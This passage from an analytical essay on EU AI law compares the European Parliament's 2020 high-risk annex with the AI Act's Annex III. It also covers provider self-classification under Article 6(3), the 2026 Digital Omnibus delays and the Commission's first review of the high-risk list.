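On the loose reading, the authority considers sector and use together but does not need both to be on the list. A clearly dangerous use could make up for an unlisted sector, so both systems could be high-risk.

This reading has some support in the articles, which would have been the binding part of the law. Paragraph 14 belongs to the resolution, not the requested regulation. In the regulation, "cumulative" describes the list, not the criteria, and Article 14 introduces the criteria with "such as", as though there might be others. The Polish version, the European Parliament's *Ramy aspektów etycznych sztucznej inteligencji, robotyki i powiązanych z nimi technologii* (2020), adds to the doubt by translating "cumulative" in three different ways. Its word in Article 14, *zbiorczy*,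 means "collective", which suggests a single combined list more than a double condition. The Romanian version uses *cumulativă* in both Article 14 and the annex.

The loose reading also gives every entry in the annex a purpose. Under the strict reading, the entry for political campaigns covers almost nothing, and drafters do not usually list a use in order to exclude it. But the members who negotiated the annex dealt with sectors and uses separately, and may not have checked how removing a sector would affect the uses that depended on it.

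An even looser version, in which matching either part is enough, is too broad. A hospital's appointment-scheduling system would be a candidate for high-risk status because healthcare is a listed sector, although the Commission had devised its two-part test to exclude exactly that kind of system.

The strict reading is better, mainly because of paragraph 14 and the history of the test. Under that reading, the rules would have had obvious gaps, but the Commission could have closed them by delegated act if neither the Parliament nor the Council objected. It could have covered both the landfill system and the voter-targeting tool just by adding "environment" and "elections" to the sectors.

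## What the AI Act kept and what it changed

The AI Act kept the idea of a list but, unlike the 2020 annex, pairs each use with an area. Its Annex III names eight areas, such as employment and education, and lists specific uses under each. The bigger change is that, in most cases, the company that makes a system now applies the list to classify it.

### Four levels and two routes

The requested regulation had two levels, and the Act has four. The top level covers practices that Article 5 bans, such as harmful manipulation, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and recognising emotions at work or in schools. High-risk systems come next and must meet requirements before anyone sells or uses them. Some other systems have only transparency duties, such as making clear that a chatbot is a machine. All remaining systems face no new requirements, according to the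 legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers must keep technical documentation, comply with copyright law and summarise the training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it and report incidents. These duties apply to the model itself, whereas high-risk status depends on what a finished system is for. The 2021 proposal had no such rules, and Smuha attributes their addition to the rapid spread of generative AI after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

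A system can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Those laws must also require an outside body to check the product. Software that controls the dose from an infusion pump is a likely example. The 2020 text had no separate route for products, so it would have had to cover such software through its entries for healthcare and medical treatments.

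The other route is through Annex III. Under the 2021 proposal, any system that matched an entry was high-risk. Article 6(3) of the final Act exempts a matching system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, can claim the exemption if the system only does one of the following:

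- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing human review
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

A program that sorts job applications by date would probably qualify for the exemption, while one that ranks the applicants would not. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work.

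The 2020 text left open whether matching the annex is enough to make a technology high-risk. The Act settles this by treating a match as a presumption that the provider can rebut. An app for marking spelling tests would be presumed high-risk, because Annex III covers the evaluation of learning outcomes. Its maker would then have to show that marking spelling is a narrow procedural task and that the app does not profile pupils.

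### What happened to the 2020 list

The table follows nine items from the resolution to the Act. The Parliament's 2023 position is the set of amendments it adopted on 14 June that year, before the final negotiations with the Council. Cabral's *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems under the AI Act* sets out the final Annex III entry by entry.

| Item | Resolution, 2020 | Proposal, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Act, 2024 |
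|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Sector and use | In Annex III | Kept | Kept |
| Student assessment | Sector and use | In Annex III | Kept; detection of cheating added | Kept, with detection of cheating |
| Credit | Sector and use | Creditworthiness, with an exception for small providers' own use | Kept; exception for fraud detection instead | As in 2023 |
| Insurance | Sector only | Absent | Eligibility for life and health insurance | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance |
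| Elections | Use only | Absent | Returned: systems for influencing voters, and large social media platforms' recommender systems | Systems for influencing voters only |
| Health care | Sector and use | Medical devices through product law; emergency dispatch in Annex III | Eligibility for healthcare services and emergency patient triage added | As in 2023 |
| Transport | Sector, with automated driving and traffic management as uses | Safety components in road traffic management; vehicles left to their own laws | Rail and air traffic added | Road traffic only; vehicles left to their own laws |
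| Defence | Sector and use | Purely military systems outside the law | Outside the law | Military, defence and national security systems outside the law |
| Waste and emissions | Uses only | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Recruitment, student assessment and credit remained high-risk uses at every stage. The Commission dropped defence at the first stage, in its proposal. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, which reproduces the proposal's recitals, shows that the Commission excluded purely military systems where their use falls under the EU's common foreign and security policy, which has its own treaty rules. The Council, which represents the governments, brought insurance back by adding life and health cover in its position of December 2022.

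Under the strict reading of the 2020 text, the high-risk rules did not cover voter-targeting software because it fitted none of the listed sectors. Annex III of the AI Act now covers systems intended to influence how people vote, except those whose output voters never see. A party's software would therefore be high-risk if it sends tailored messages to voters itself. If it only ranks voters for campaign staff, the party could argue that the exception applies.

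Waste-sorting software at a landfill site is still not on the high-risk list, and adding it is now harder. The 2020 text would have let the Commission add "environment" as a sector by delegated act. Under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Adding a new area requires new legislation. However, the Commission's power lasts five years and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, whereas the power in the 2020 draft would have expired.

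Cabral argues that such a list leaves people unprotected against uses that nobody foresaw and gives companies less certainty than its supporters expect. He would have preferred a general test of risk, and points out that the Act already contains the elements of one. Such a test would have partly restored the approach of García del Blanco's committee draft, with more precise criteria. It would also have made it difficult again to predict how an authority would apply the test.

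### Who decides

García del Blanco's draft had a public authority decide whether a technology was high-risk and then whether it complied. Under the Act, the provider usually makes both judgements. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. Biometric systems may need a check by a notified body (an independent organisation approved by a member state), but a provider can usually avoid this by fully applying the official technical standards. For regulated products, the procedure in the product law applies.

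After a provider claims the exemption, national authorities can ask for its written reasons, reclassify the system, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

In 2023 the Parliament tried to keep some control before sale. Its amendments would have required a provider that thought its Annex III system posed no significant risk to notify the national authority, which would have had three months to object. The final Act requires only that the provider document its assessment and register the system in an EU database.

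There are good practical reasons to let providers decide. They know their systems best, and an authority that had to assess every candidate would need a large expert staff. The EU's experience since 2024 supports this. In May 2026 member states were still designating their authorities, according to the European Commission's *Informe adoptado de conformidad con el artículo 112, apartado 1, del Reglamento* (2026), the Spanish text of its first review of Annex III. If the law had required an official decision before each sale, many companies would have had no authority to apply to.

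The argument against the exemption relies on an incentive that critics had pointed out in the earlier debate. A high-risk label costs money, so a provider in doubt has a reason to choose the lower category. The exemption makes misclassification more serious, because if a provider wrongly claims it, the provider avoids all the high-risk requirements.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody knows how honestly or accurately providers will classify their systems. The existing evidence is about whether the criteria are clear enough to apply. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI assessed 106 business systems against the draft law. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and the other 40% were unclear. The final text and later guidance may have reduced the unclear share, but the European Commission acknowledged in its 2026 review that it could not always assess specific systems because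 little guidance was available.

Unclear criteria would also have been a problem under García del Blanco's design, since 27 authorities might have given different answers. But unclear criteria do more damage when whoever applies them saves money by choosing one answer. His design was better on this point, provided that governments paid for enough staff. The Parliament's 2023 version looks like the most sensible compromise, since it would have required an official check only for providers that claimed an exemption.

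### How much the resolution influenced the Act

Recital 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) states that the regulation "ensures the protection of ethical principles, as specifically requested by the European Parliament", with a footnote citing the resolution of 20 October 2020. The legislators kept this wording from the Commission's 2021 proposal. The proposal's explanatory memorandum also cited von der Leyen's promise on legislative requests and stated that the Commission had taken the resolution into account.

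The Commission presented its bill as an answer to the Parliament. This is weak evidence that the bill's content came from the resolution, because in the recital the Commission credits the resolution with a general aim and not with any article or list entry. The Commission also had a political reason to give the Parliament credit, since it needed the Parliament's votes.

Most of what the two texts share was already in the White Paper, including the restriction of the main duties to high-risk AI. The White Paper also called for checking a system's compliance before it reached the market. When the Parliament voted, the Commission already had AI legislation in its work programme, Agence Europe reported.

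Annex III is a better place to look for the resolution's influence, because the White Paper named few specific uses. Four of the resolution's fourteen entries for uses have a clear counterpart in the 2021 version of the annex: recruitment, student assessment, credit and traffic management. Recruitment came from the White Paper, and the other three are obvious enough that the Commission and the Parliament could have chosen them independently. The Commission also listed many uses that the Parliament did not, such as police lie detectors, emergency dispatch and worker monitoring.

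Other major features of the Act came from outside the resolution. The checks before sale, the declarations and the notified bodies follow the EU's general system of product-safety law, and Smuha describes the Act as essentially product-safety legislation. The bans are closer to what EDRi, Access Now and Alexandra Geese wanted in 2020 than to the text the Parliament adopted. The Commission rejected the most distinctive part of García del Blanco's scheme, which was having a public authority decide what counts as high-risk.

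The resolution probably made it easier for the Commission to propose a binding law, and it may have encouraged the move from a list of sectors to a list of uses. Any further influence is hard to show. The Parliament had a clearer effect later, when it could amend the bill. In 2023 members voted to put elections back on the list, and the Council then had to negotiate over the entry.

García del Blanco did not lead those negotiations. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of García del Blanco's group, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew, wrote the draft report for the internal market and civil liberties committees. The Legal Affairs Committee, which had led on the 2020 resolution and approved assessment by public authorities, was one of five committees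 that gave opinions. It was therefore no longer in charge when the Parliament negotiated over who would classify AI systems.

### The 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for regulated products. On 24 July 2026, nine days before the first date, the EU published a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most of the Act still began to apply in August, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes, but the amendments postponed the high-risk duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, gives the dates now in force:

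- 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products

The legislators delayed the duties for high-risk AI mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and inspection bodies. The Commission had wanted the duties to begin once it confirmed that the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around.

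The duties do not apply to systems put on the market before these dates unless their design changes significantly. A recruitment program sold in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The amendments did not change the entries in Annex III, but they narrowed the route by which AI in regulated products counts as high-risk. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendments also moved machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

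Providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption must still register, although the Commission had proposed to drop this duty. The entry is now shorter and no longer has to summarise why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. Outsiders can therefore see which condition a company relies on but not its reasoning, which weakens one of the few outside checks on self-classification.

Supervision became more centralized at the same time. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, gained sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system is high-risk and needs an independent check before sale, the AI Office is responsible for the check but must have notified bodies carry it out. This gives an EU body part of the role that García del Blanco had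 wanted for a European agency, although the provider still classifies the system first.

The amendments also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans are due to apply from 2 December 2026. The ban on selling such systems covers those designed to produce this material and those that lack adequate safeguards against producing it.

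### The first review of Annex III

The Act requires the Commission to review Annex III every year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the first review missed its deadline of August 2025. The review appeared on 20 May 2026 and proposed no change to the annex.

The European Commission relied partly on a consultation that drew 547 responses. About 20% of respondents suggested adding entries to the high-risk list or widening existing ones. The Commission said a substantial number were satisfied with the list, but it included everyone who had skipped the question. Many member states thought it was too early for changes because nobody had yet applied the high-risk rules. That is a fair reason to wait, but the next reviews will face the same problem because the rules have been postponed.

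The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. Roughly one in ten probably fell within an area of Annex III. The listed uses covered a substantial share of these, but a considerable number had no clear match. Many of those involved political disinformation, often with fake videos. A video generator that a campaign uses to influence an election is not necessarily "intended" for that purpose, and the Commission promised to clarify the point in guidelines. Most of the incidents came from press reports, so the figures are weak evidence of how common each harm is.

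Some of the gaps that the Commission chose to monitor are similar to issues argued over in 2020. Respondents asked why the insurance entry covers life and health policies but not motor and home policies. Others raised tenant screening, debt collection and chatbots that offer emotional support. The 2020 annex would not have covered some of these any better, since it listed insurance as a sector but named no insurance uses.

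Companies are still waiting for final guidance on such cases. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reported that the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft when the amendments appeared in July. The Commission is next due to review the listed uses in 2026, but does not have to review the eight areas until 2 August 2028. Waste and emissions are unlikely to return to the list before then.
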